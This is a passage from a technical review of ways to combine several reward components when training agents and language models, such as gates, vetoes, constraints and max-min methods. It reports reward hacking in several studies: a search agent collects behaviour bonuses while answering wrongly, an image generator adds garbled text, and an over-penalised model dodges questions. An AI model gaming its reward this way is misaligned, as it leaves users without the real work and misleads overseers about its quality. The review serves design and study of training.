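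| Setting for harmlessness | Wins on harmlessness | Ties on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper losses and flatter gains (β = 2, γ = 1) | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Flatter gains only (β = 1, γ = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Steeper losses only (β = 2, γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% |

When the rule only flattened gains, the model dodged questions and its helpfulness collapsed. The formula alone doesn't explain this, because a lighter penalty for harm should make dodging less attractive. Steepening losses without flattening gains did almost as well overall as the full method, so most of the benefit may come from doubling the penalty below zero.

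Maura-Rivero and colleagues also used a threshold of zero for every prompt, the choice that failed for the log-sigmoid. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the curves and the transformed scores differ. But zero worked here only after a search over settings on validation data, and there is no reason to expect it to suit another reward model.

### Lowering the weight of a mastered component

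The rules so far look at the scores of one option. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead look at how well the model does on average. Their method, SA-MRPO, standardises each reward within its group of responses, as GDPO does, and then adds them with the weights

w(1 − s)^γ.

Here w is the designer's weight and s is the component's saturation, which is its average reward over the current batch, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible reward and 1 is the highest. The exponent γ, which is unrelated to the γ in the Inada-inspired rule, controls how strongly saturation reduces the weight. The method is GDPO when γ = 0.

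Suppose a model has reached 95% of the possible reward for brevity and 30% for correctness. With γ = 0.5, equal weights of 1 become 0.22 and 0.84. The short wrong answer from the earlier example has advantages of 1 for brevity and −0.5 for correctness. Its total advantage falls from 0.5 to about −0.2, so training discourages it.

In mathematics, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 11.5% to 16.5%. Its responses exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but never in more than 1.7% of cases. Each of these results comes from one training run. In programming, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks, but it also produced more programs with errors on three of the four.

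A further experiment trained a reasoning model to give shorter answers, with two or three runs per method. SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 reached an average accuracy of 49.9%, compared with 47.4% for SAW and 42.6% for GDPO. The spread between runs was about 2 points, so the lead over SAW is uncertain. Answers were about 855 tokens long with SAW and SA-MRPO but 487 with GDPO, so the extra length may explain part of the lead over GDPO.

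Unlike the soft minimum, this method doesn't protect the lowest score of an individual response. If 99% of responses get full marks for safety and the rest get none, then at γ = 1 the weight on safety falls to a hundredth of its original value. Training then hardly discourages the rare dangerous response. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that nothing in the method forces the model to keep what it has already learned. The method suits components such as format or length, where an occasional failure does little harm. A designer who includes a safety component should leave its weight fixed or set a lower limit for it.

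### Choosing the curvature

For the soft minimum, the designer can choose k by deciding how much more a point should count on a lower component. If it should count ten times as much on a component that is 3 points lower than another, then exp(3k) = 10, which gives k = 0.77. The designer can also fit k to a ranking of a few examples, as with the weights of a sum. In the server example, the careful plan ranks first for any k between 0.024 and 1.87. Examples with larger losses or smaller differences narrow this range. If no k fits all the examples, the components probably need different scales.

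Published settings transfer poorly because each depends on the scale of the scores and on the task. Even within Wang, Chen and colleagues' experiments, the preferred γ ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. It is safer to train with several values, each about three times the last, and compare the results on each component separately.

If the curvature is too weak, the results look like those of a weighted sum. One component keeps rising while another falls, and the chosen options have very uneven scores. If the curvature is too strong, the agent ignores large gains in other components to make tiny improvements in its lowest one. A language model may start to dodge questions, which keeps its harmlessness score high but lowers its helpfulness.

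The shares from the soft minimum show the same problem earlier. If the shares of three components always stay near a third, the rule is in effect an average. If one component nearly always has a share above 95%, the rule is in effect the minimum. For rules with a reference or threshold, the designer can count how many responses lie above that value. The value is too high if hardly any do, and too low if nearly all do from the start.

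Steep curves also magnify prediction errors. If the agent predicts −5 instead of −4 for the fast plan's side effects, its SFELLA total falls by another 94 points, while a plain sum falls by 1. This error is harmless if the plan is bad anyway, but if a component wrongly predicts −5 for a good plan, no realistic gain elsewhere can make up for it. A smooth rule with a steep lower half is therefore as vulnerable to one faulty component as the minimum is. A straight line below the threshold, as in the Inada-inspired rule, limits the effect of such errors, but it also lets a large enough gain on an untransformed component outweigh a serious harm.

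## Thresholds, gates and vetoes

A designer who doesn't want gains on one component to outweigh harm on another can use some components to restrict the agent's choices and have the agent maximise the others.

### Putting one component first

A lexicographic rule compares options on the most important component and uses the next component only to break ties. If the server agent puts side effects first, it picks the minimal plan, which has the highest value for side effects, 1.5. Predicted values rarely tie exactly, so task progress would hardly ever affect the choice.

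Thresholded lexicographic choice is designed to create ties by treating all values at or above a component's threshold as equal. In the definition that *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses, the agent replaces each component value Q with min(τ, Q) before comparing, where τ is that component's threshold. With a threshold of 0 on side effects and none on progress, the fast plan scores −4 on side effects and the other three plans score 0. Progress breaks the tie, so the agent picks the careful plan. Raising the side-effect threshold to 1.2 makes it pick the minimal plan, and lowering it to −5 makes it pick the fast one.

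Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) studied nonlinear rules of this kind in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. Smith and colleagues describe a low-impact agent as having a primary objective for its task and a safety objective for leaving everything else alone. The thresholded method in the comparison with SFELLA put the safety objective first in this way.

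If every plan misses the threshold, the agent takes the one that comes closest, so this rule, unlike the unanimity rule, doesn't need a default action. On the server that is about to crash, the agent empties the recycle bins, because that plan's side-effect value of −2 is the highest of the three.

Capping makes the values harder to learn, because a capped total is no longer the sum of its parts. Suppose an action loses 2 points now and leads to a gain of 3 later. Its true total is 1, which a threshold of 0 caps at 0. An agent that stores only capped values records the later gain as 0, so it calculates −2 + 0 = −2 and wrongly rejects the action. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) notes that earlier methods for such problems were heuristics without guarantees, and that some agents never reached their goal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective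 Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence for its algorithms, which maximise the first reward, then the second as far as the first allows, and so on.

### A weight that rises while a constraint is broken

In constrained optimisation, the agent maximises one component's average while keeping another's at or above a set level. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. The trained model should be as helpful as possible, but its average safety score must exceed the original model's by a chosen margin. Because the required level is relative to the original model's score, the safety model's zero point on each prompt doesn't affect the constraint.

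The usual method turns the constraint into a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Let h be a response's safety score minus the required level. The developer trains the model on the reward r + λh, measures the average of h, and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ − α × average of h),

where α sets the step size. While the constraint is broken, the average of h is negative and λ rises. Once the model is safer than required, λ falls again.

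Suppose a model can give a full answer, with a helpfulness of 2 and a safety of 0, or a cautious answer, with a helpfulness of 0 and a safety of 1. The original model gives each half the time, and training includes a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from it. The developer wants at least 70% of answers to be cautious. With a safety weight λ of 0, only 12% of the trained model's answers are cautious. If α is 1, λ rises to 0.58, 1.09 and 1.50 over the first three rounds, then approaches 2.85, where 70% of answers are cautious. The result is an ordinary weighted sum, with a weight that the procedure found from the developer's chosen level of safety.

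Each update in this example requires retraining the model with the new weight. Training only a little between updates takes less compute, but the weight and the model can then keep changing in response to each other without settling. Huang and colleagues instead find the final weight before training. Because of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy for any λ has an explicit formula, so they can estimate the right λ from scored responses of the original model and then train only once. They also warn that one earlier method leaves out the lower limit of zero, so λ could become negative and reward the model for being less safe.

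A constraint on an average permits individual violations. In the example, 30% of the answers score 0 on safety, yet the constraint is met. Very safe responses to harmless prompts can also offset unsafe responses to dangerous ones, unless the developer sets a separate constraint for each kind of prompt. If no policy can meet the constraint, λ keeps rising, and the model becomes less and less helpful without ever becoming safe enough.

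### Verma's search agent

A gate makes one component count only if another meets a condition. Verma adopted one after a weighted sum had failed. He was training a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching for information. A reward for correct answers alone had stopped improving below the level of a smaller published agent, so he added four components for behaviour. His reward was

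F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions,

with a weight on each of the last four. F1, between 0 and 1, measures how far the answer overlaps with the reference answer. Grounding measures how much of the answer the retrieved text supports. The penalties are for the number of searches, near-duplicate searches and malformed tool calls.

At step 500, the agent matched the reference answer exactly on about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. Around 88% of its answers counted as grounded. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Suspecting that long responses were being cut off, Verma doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

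He concludes that the agent had earned the points for good behaviour without answering correctly, and that new weights would only have changed how it did so. The falling accuracy supports the first claim. He also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but his log has about one query at step 1,000, so the agent may instead have learned to search once, repeat what it found and avoid the penalties.

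His replacement multiplies the behaviour score by a gate:

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × behaviour,

where σ is the sigmoid and "behaviour" is the weighted total of the other four components. The gate is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. These invented cases show the effect.

| Answer | F1 | Behaviour | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but well-behaved | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
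| Half right, no credit for behaviour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right and well-behaved | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.44 |

Verma reports that the exploit stopped. A smooth gate is useful because it gives a nearly correct answer some credit for good behaviour. Verma prefers it to a yes-or-no gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this kind of training never differentiates the reward.

The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer gets the same reward after twenty pointless searches as after one. When the answer is right, a behaviour score below about −1.37 makes the total negative, which is worse than the reward for a wrong answer. A designer who copies this formula should limit the size of the penalties or leave them outside the gate.

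To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Verma removed or changed them one at a time.

| Change | How far the run got | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | Stopped around step 600 | Collapsed, with many needless searches |
| Weighted sum without a gate | Completed | Survived, but did worse |
| Constant in place of the adaptive gate | Completed | Worst of the changes to the reward's form |
| No grounding | Out of memory around step 618 | Suggests that grounding matters |
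| No cost penalty | Paused around step 250 | No conclusion |
| No redundancy penalty | Not yet run | None |

He describes these outcomes but gives no scores. He also writes in one chapter that the ungated sum collapsed and in another that it survived but did worse. This evidence comes from one practitioner's work on small models, and it shows more clearly that the weighted sum failed than that the gate caused the recovery. Some of the agent's limits were unrelated to the reward. Allowing it four turns per question, so that it could search again after reading a result, raised its accuracy on multi-search questions by about 15 percentage points.

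### How standardising weakens a gate

A gate on the raw reward can lose its effect once training standardises the components separately, as GDPO does. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, programming, following instructions and writing. Each task had a primary reward for success, which gated a reward for staying within a reference length. The length reward counted in full if the primary reward was at least 0.5, and was otherwise capped at the primary reward.

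Suppose all eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct, but one is slightly longer than the rest, which lowers its length reward by 0.01. The primary reward is the same for all eight, so it doesn't affect their relative scores. Standardising magnifies the small difference in length reward, giving the longer response a score of −2.47. In a group with four wrong responses and four correct ones that receive the full length reward, each wrong response scores −1.87. Training therefore discourages a slightly long correct answer more strongly than a wrong one. When the primary reward has more than two levels, the length reward can also reverse the ranking of responses, for example by favouring a short program that passes 60% of its tests over a long one that passes 80%.

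Removing the gated rewards wasn't a good solution either. Compared with GDPO, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3.

CONCUR keeps the gated rewards but changes their standardised scores as little as possible to meet two conditions. A response with a higher primary reward can't get a lower score, and all responses with the maximum primary reward get the same score. Suppose three programs pass 60%, 80% and 100% of their tests and have standardised length scores of 0, −1 and 1. The first two are in the wrong order, so CONCUR replaces both with their average, −0.5, and leaves the third at 1. In the mathematics group of eight correct answers, every length score becomes 0.

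The table shows average scores over 15 benchmarks. CONCUR-T always applies both conditions, while CONCUR-A drops the condition for maximum scores when the gated reward's order has mostly matched the primary reward's.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CONCUR-T | CONCUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 54.7 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 57.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
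| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 55.3 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 59.4 |

Both versions also had higher averages than five other methods and than GDPO without the gated rewards. Mathematics improved most, by at least 6.3 points over GDPO. Halving the weight of the gated rewards helped mathematics much less, because even a small weight determines the ranking when all answers are correct. The gains in writing are less certain, because the judge model used in the evaluation had also scored the responses in training. Under a different judge, CONCUR still beat GDPO on writing for all three models, but five of the seven other methods beat CONCUR for OLMo.

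CONCUR is the wrong choice for a designer who wants correct answers to be short. With CONCUR-T, correct mathematics answers are judged only on correctness, and their average length reward fell during training. The benchmark scores don't reflect this drop because the benchmarks don't measure length. The first condition also has no margin, so even a trivial difference in the primary reward takes precedence over the gated one. This is reasonable when the primary reward comes from a test suite, but less so when it comes from a noisy judge. All the evidence comes from one mixture of tasks.

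### Full and partial vetoes

A veto cancels the reward when a named component fails. Developers often use one with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks in each response. In *CARE* (2026), some criteria test for known tricks that raise the score without improving the response. Each of these checks returns 0 or 1, and the method multiplies the ordinary reward by the results, so one failed check reduces the reward to zero.

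Multiplying the reward by zero works as a veto only if zero is the lowest possible reward. If penalties have already brought a response to −2, the veto raises its score to zero. The developer also has to apply the veto before standardising, because standardised rewards average zero and a vetoed response would look like an ordinary one.

Other methods cancel less of the reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on questions about images, withdraws the credit for the answer and the rubric when a response makes a listed mistake. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of agents, divides the rubric into dimensions, and a response that breaks a strict criterion gets a penalty score only on the dimension containing that criterion. Suppose a response scores 0.9 on three equally weighted dimensions, and a violation reduces one score to 0. Its average is still 0.6, which beats a harmless response that scores 0.5 on all three.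 A partial veto like this therefore suits faults that other qualities are allowed to outweigh.

A designer can also require several criteria to be met together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups the criteria of a rubric and awards a group's weight only if the response meets all of them. With two groups of three equally weighted criteria, a response that meets two in each group scores four sixths under a simple count but zero under the grouped rule. A response that meets all three in one group and none in the other scores half under both rules.

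A coding reward awarded only if all tests pass is the same rule with a single group. It gives no credit to a program that handles the easy cases and fails the one that matters. But if a program has an independent 80% chance of passing each of ten tests, it passes all ten only 11% of the time, and about 40% of groups of eight such programs have none that passes them all. Leng and colleagues instead used the share of tests passed, which still distinguishes between programs in such a group but also rewards incomplete ones.

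### A veto in an image generator

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combine standardising, gates and a veto in one reward. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, on three components: a preference score learned from about 5 million human votes, a checklist of what the prompt asks for, and a checklist of unwanted additions. They standardise each component separately, then add the three with equal weights.

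A gate applies the checklist of unwanted additions only to prompts that call for strict adherence. For a prompt like "a country road in an Impressionist style", adding flowers is a legitimate choice. A language model classifies the prompts in advance, and it agreed with human labels on whether a prompt is strict 89.5% of the time.

After a first round of training, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled text, and it made images photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each exploit and a gate that limits each detector to the prompts where it applies. If a detector fires, a positive preference score becomes zero and a negative one stays the same. The detectors never add reward, so the model can't get reward just by satisfying them.

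The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's image to the original model's, for training with two different preference scores.

| Training reward | Ban and colleagues' preference score | PickScore, a public one |
|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| No detectors, additions checklist on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Detectors as a veto on every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |
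| Detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |

The veto worked much better than adding the detectors' results to the reward, but the model trained with it did no better overall than the one trained without detectors. Clean text did account for more of its wins, 9% compared with 3%. The effect may be small partly because the veto is mild. Zero is the average preference score, so an image with garbled text can still come out ahead if it does well on the checklists. Averaging the parameters of the models trained with and without the veto raised the win rates to 66.0% and 62.6%. Each result comes from one training run, at the best of five saved points.

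### Hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution

Developers can also state a veto in words. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and is central to their training. The model is mostly meant to weigh considerations such as education, privacy and protection from harm against each other. But a few hard constraints apply whatever instructions it receives, such as never helping to create biological weapons or child sexual abuse material.

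The fixed limits in Anthropic's constitution are not weighed against other considerations, so no benefit can justify breaking one. Anthropic says fixed rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw, so it reserves them for a few cases with very high stakes. The constitution describes intended behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that training may not always achieve it.

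A refusal satisfies any rule that only forbids helping with something, so such rules can't conflict. Refusing might, however, break a rule that required the model to prevent a harm. A permitted refusal can still be a bad choice. Anthropic says that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice", since it can withhold useful information or leave legitimate work undone. Refusal is a default action that always passes the veto, but the model still has to weigh it against the other actions that pass.

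### Failures and their signs

If every response in a group fails the veto, all of them get the same reward and GRPO has nothing to learn from. When each response has a 5% chance of passing, this happens in 66% of groups of eight. At 1%, it happens in 92%. Developers can detect this by recording the share of groups whose rewards are all equal. Verma's gate has the same weakness, because it stays closed if almost no answer is even partly right. He recommends training on good examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. Scoring violations by severity is also an option, since training can then still favour the less serious ones.

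An agent often ends up close to a threshold, as it does under the unanimity rule, because further gains in a capped component add no reward while gains in the uncapped components still do. A gate can also create a jump in the total reward. Under the rule that Leng and colleagues used, a response that earns the full reward for length has a total of 0.98 when its primary reward is 0.49, and 1.5 when it is 0.50. If scores cluster just above the threshold, people should check whether those cases are acceptable, because a tiny error in the score may be all that separates them from a failure.

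A faulty veto can block good behaviour or miss bad behaviour. The records suggested for the minimum rule help to find both errors. In the image experiment, the detectors applied to every prompt probably blocked styles that users had asked for. If a veto fires less often as training goes on, the model may have stopped the bad behaviour or found a form of it that the detector misses, so people need to inspect some of the cases that passed.

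### Choosing between a gate, a veto and a constraint

1. If a single violation is unacceptable, use a veto. Training with a veto makes violations rarer but doesn't exclude them, so an agent that compares options before acting should also apply the veto at that point. Choose a default action, or use a thresholded lexicographic rule if the agent has to do something even when every option fails.
2. If occasional violations are tolerable but the average has to reach a known level, use a constraint. Set the level separately for each kind of task where a good average could hide a bad case.
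3. If a component has value only when another one succeeds, such as brevity in a correct answer, use a gate. Check whether standardising later undoes it.
4. If none of these applies, use a weighted sum or a smooth rule.
5. Before training, apply the chosen rule to several hundred outputs of the current model. If most groups get identical rewards, make the task easier or add partial credit. Have people check some of the outputs that the rule blocks and some that it lets through.

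## Nonlinear rules over many steps and under chance

When an agent acts over many steps, a designer who has chosen a nonlinear rule also has to decide when to apply it. Component scores arrive step by step and the outcome may depend on chance, so the designer has to choose the order of three operations: taking the minimum over components, adding over time and averaging over possible outcomes.

Suppose plan X earns (5, 0) at the first step and (0, 5) at the second. Plan Y earns (2, 2) at both steps. Plan Z earns either (10, 0) or (0, 10), depending on a coin toss.

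| Plan | Minimum at each step, then add | Minimum of each outcome's totals, then average | Minimum of the expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Plan Y scores highest in the first column and plan X in the second, while X and Z tie in the third. Any plan's score stays the same or rises from left to right, because taking the minimum later allows more trade-offs. Adding over time before taking the minimum lets a good step make up for a bad one, and averaging over outcomes first also lets a lucky outcome make up for an unlucky one.

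Applying the minimum at each step makes sense if a later step can't repair the harm, as when the server agent destroys the only copy of a file. It works badly for tasks whose steps serve different components. An agent that first frees space and then informs the owners would get no credit for either step, because each scores zero on one component.

### Two criteria under chance

A return is the total reward from one run. Suppose G is the list of returns, one for each reward component, and E is the average over chance. A nonlinear aggregation rule f can be applied after or before averaging. Averaging first gives f(E[G]), the utility of expected returns, also called scalarised expected returns. Applying f first gives E[f(G)], the expected utility of returns, also called expected scalarised returns.

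With the minimum as f, plan Z beats plan Y on the first criterion and loses to it on the second.

The right criterion depends on whether one run can make up for another. A delivery company that makes thousands of trips may care only about its average speed and average fuel use, so the utility of expected returns fits. A patient who receives a treatment once doesn't benefit when someone else has a better result, so the expected utility of returns is the right criterion. That criterion is usually also better for a safety component, because a harmless run that achieves nothing doesn't undo the damage from a harmful one.

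### Why ordinary value learning fails

Most methods that learn values rely on the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′)],

where V(s) is the highest expected return from state s, r is the reward for action a, and s′ is the next state. An agent can store one number for each state because its past rewards add the same amount to every possible continuation. They can't change which continuation is best.

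When an agent maximizes the minimum of its total rewards, its best choice can depend on what it has already earned, even if the state and the options are the same. Suppose it can choose between (0, 5) and (2, 2) at its last step. If it has already earned (5, 0), the first option brings its totals to (5, 5) and the second to (7, 2), so the first is better. If it has earned (0, 5) instead, the totals would be (0, 10) and (2, 7), so the second is better.

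An agent that takes the minimum of its predicted future values ignores this past. It compares a minimum of 0 with a minimum of 2, so it always picks (2, 2). Byrnes's separate predictions don't solve the problem by themselves, even if each is accurate.

The designer can fix the equation by adding the running totals to the state. The agent then learns a value for each combination of situation and totals, and its reward at each step is the change in the lowest total. Plan X earns 0 at the first step, when its totals are (5, 0), and 5 at the second, when they reach (5, 5). Plan Y earns 2 at each step. If the totals start at zero, these rewards add up to the final minimum, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise the average final minimum. If later rewards count for less, the designer must also add the time step to the state and discount each component before adding it to its running total.

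Adding the running totals to the state makes the learning problem much larger. If each of two totals can take any whole value from 0 to 100, every original state becomes 10,201 states. A neural network can treat similar totals alike, but it still has more to learn.

This repair works for the expected utility of returns, where the agent takes the minimum outcome by outcome, but not for the utility of expected returns. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. The first offers (10, 0) or (4, 4), and the second offers (0, 10) or (4, 4). Taking the extreme option in both rooms gives expected totals of (5, 5), and taking (4, 4) in both gives (4, 4). Taking the extreme option in only one room gives (7, 2) or (2, 7), whose minimum of 2 is worse than either. So the best choice in the first room depends on what the agent would have done in the second, and the running totals don't show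 this because they are (0, 0) in both rooms.

### Is it still one objective?

Byrnes once asked whether combining component values with a nonlinear function is just ordinary single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a theorem that answers much of this question. It applies under these conditions:

- The single reward must work in the original environment, with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor. The discount factor lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is the same for every component.
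- There is a finite number of components. Their rewards, like the single reward, depend only on the current state and action.
- The aggregation rule ranks all policies, including those that choose at random, and uses only their expected discounted totals.
- The single reward must give exactly the same ranking of all policies.

If a single reward can do this, then by the theorem some weighted sum of the components can too, possibly with negative weights. A rule whose ranking differs from that of every weighted sum therefore has no equivalent single reward in that environment.

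This is because the highest-minimum rule violates independence. Under the minimum of expected totals, plan Z's coin toss scores higher than either of its possible outcomes, which can't happen under any single reward.

Skalse and Abate conclude that the highest-minimum rule has no equivalent single reward unless one component's expected total is never above any other's, in which case only that component matters. Their exception is slightly too narrow. If one component is always twice another and both can be positive or negative, neither is always the lower one, yet their minimum ranks policies in the same order as either component alone.

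They reach similar conclusions for lexicographic choice, for counting how many components reach their thresholds, and for maximising one component once another reaches a set level. Each conclusion has exceptions where the extra components make no real difference. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but needed a separate proof, because an agent can have infinitely many possible histories and its policies can produce only some of the possible gambles.

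Requiring the whole ranking to match is demanding. Skalse and Abate justify it by pointing out that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be best, and that policy never chooses at random or uses memory, a single reward is easy to write. It gives 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action. But the designer would already have to know the right action in every state.

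Even this weaker requirement rules out some goals. No reward of this kind can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because any policy that mixes equally good actions is equally good. The same problem affects "always go in the same direction". If going left throughout and going right throughout are both best, so is switching between them.

Skalse and Abate explain their theorem with an agent that chooses between earning a point on one component and a point on another, and may need to remember which component has fewer points. This explanation fits the minimum of actual totals better than the minimum of expected totals, which their definition uses. In this example, an agent can maximize the minimum expected total without memory by choosing each action with equal probability at every step.

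The second theorem covers curves applied to a single component's total, such as the logarithm. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank every conceivable history in the same order, one reward's total must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the other's. The designer therefore can't reproduce the logarithm of a total by giving a different reward at each step. An exception is a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible history, so the reward can depend on that history. Adding running totals to the state has a similar effect, because the reward can then depend on the relevant part of the past.

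Byrnes's description therefore fits a weighted sum and a minimum applied at each step. It also fits the minimum of actual totals once the state includes the running totals. Under the theorem's conditions, it generally doesn't fit the minimum of expected totals. In every case, reducing the components to one number before learning would lose the two benefits Byrnes wanted from separate values.

### Max-min reinforcement learning

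A single fixed reward can't reproduce the ranking, but an algorithm can still find a policy with the highest minimum. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this for expected totals by using weighted sums whose weights change during training. Their method rests on the equation

max over π of minₖ Jₖ(π) = min over w of max over π of Σₖ wₖJₖ(π),

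where Jₖ(π) is policy π's expected total on component k. The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The right-hand side describes a search for the weights that make the agent's best possible weighted total as low as possible.

In their example, each step offers a choice of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). With weights of w and 1 − w, the best weighted reward per step is the largest of 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. Its lowest value is 1.5, at w = 0.5. An agent that picks the first two actions equally often also averages 1.5 on each component, so the two sides are equal.

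These weights give the right value but don't determine the right policy. With equal weights, always taking (3, 0) has the same weighted total as mixing the two actions, but its minimum is zero. Park and colleagues solve this by rewarding the policy for randomness. An action's probability is then proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is its weighted value and α controls how much randomness counts. In the example, α = 0.1 gives each of the first two actions a probability of 49.8% and (1, 1) a probability of 0.3%.

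Whether this mixing is acceptable depends partly on the length of the task. In a single step, it always leaves one component with nothing, while (1, 1) gives each component one point. Over 100 steps without discounting, an even random mix gives the lower component about 138 points on average, compared with 100 from always taking (1, 1). The randomness largely evens out over a long run, so the two criteria agree more closely. An agent that remembered its totals could alternate and get 150 on both.

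The algorithm alternates between learning values for the current weights and adjusting the weights. To estimate how changing the weights would affect the best weighted total, it makes several copies of the value network, trains each for one step with slightly different weights and fits a straight line to the results. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the total, which generally puts more weight on components that are doing badly. An accurate estimate required about 20 copies.

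Park and colleagues first tested the method in a maze with one item of one type and three of another. Their agent collected an average of 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second, compared with 0.76 and 2.56 for an agent trained on the plain average of the rewards. A third agent, trained towards the expected minimum of the totals, collected only 0.64 and 0.60. It learned slowly because its predictions started at zero and their minimum stayed there until the agent had found both types of item. Since an agent can collect all four items, the maze involves no trade-off between the types, so the test shows how well each method learned but not which rule is better.

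A traffic-light simulation is more informative because a green light for one road keeps others waiting. Each of the four roads had a reward based on the negative of its waiting time, and more cars came from the north and south. The lowest expected return across the roads was −1,455 with the new method, −2,397 with equal weights and −1,837 with the agent trained on the expected minimum. The method learned weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When the researchers kept the weights equal without changing the rest of the algorithm, the gap between the roads grew, so changing the weights appears to matter.

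*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the max-min idea to language models whose users want different things. It trains the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward across several reward models, each representing different preferences. The paper gives an impossibility result for training on a single reward when preferences differ, and tests its method with GPT-2 on sentiment and conciseness and with the larger Tulu2-7B. *MPO* (2025), which combines models trained for different preferences, derives the same link to weighted sums, in which taking the least favourable weights turns the weighted-sum objective into the max-min one.

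The minimum in this method applies to each group's average over all prompts, so good answers on one topic can offset poor ones on another, as with a constraint on an average. To prevent this, a designer could treat each combination of group and topic as a separate component.

### Projection optimisation

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) also turns a nonlinear objective into a series of weighted sums, but it starts from a target. The designer chooses a power mean, which has the minimum as a limiting case, and a level c that it should reach. All combinations of expected rewards that reach this level form the target set. The model is trained to bring its expected rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, as close to this set as possible.

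In each round, the algorithm finds the point in the target set closest to the average of the results so far. The direction from the current average to that point gives the weights for the next round. Suppose both components should reach at least 3 and the average is (1, 2). The closest point is (3, 3), so the direction is (2, 1) and the next weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the average is (5, 1), the closest point is (5, 3), so all the weight goes to the second component.

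Each round is now an ordinary weighted-sum problem. Xiong and Singh solve it with Shi and colleagues' method for mixing separately trained language models at decoding time. Once each objective has a model, the designer can change the target without training another model.

The designer has to choose c carefully. If c* is the highest minimum any policy can achieve and there are m components, the best policy for the target has a lowest value of at least

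c* − (√m + 1) × |c* − c|.

With two components, a target that is off by 0.1 therefore causes a loss of at most about 0.24. The version of the algorithm with a convergence proof returns a random mix of the policies from all its rounds. This mix can reach the target on average even if individual responses are one-sided. The practical version averages the weights instead, so the proof doesn't directly cover it.

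Xiong and Singh tested the practical version on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, running seven rounds of the algorithm with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. For a power mean with p = 0.5, they tried five sets of weights on each of two pairs of objectives. Their method came closest to the target in nine of the ten cases, though some of its leads over plain weighted mixing were tiny. Training directly on the combined reward did much worse in most cases, possibly because they had to replace negative rewards with zero, which left the model with no signal for improving them.

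The comparison with max-min training was mixed.

| Objectives | Projection optimisation | Max-min training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, humour | 1.097, 1.297 | 1.530, 1.146 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.034, 0.497 | −0.135, 0.393 |

Max-min training has the higher minimum for the first pair, at 1.146 against 1.097 for projection optimisation, but projection optimisation has the higher minimum for the second. Xiong and Singh describe the performance of projection optimisation, their method, as stable and better, but only the second row supports this. The stronger argument for their method is that changing the rule requires no retraining.

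A designer who can't decide on a rule can prepare a set of policies instead. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a method for building the set so that, for each of a wide range of rules, at least one policy is close to the best. People can then compare actual policies before they commit to a rule.

### Combining skills with the minimum

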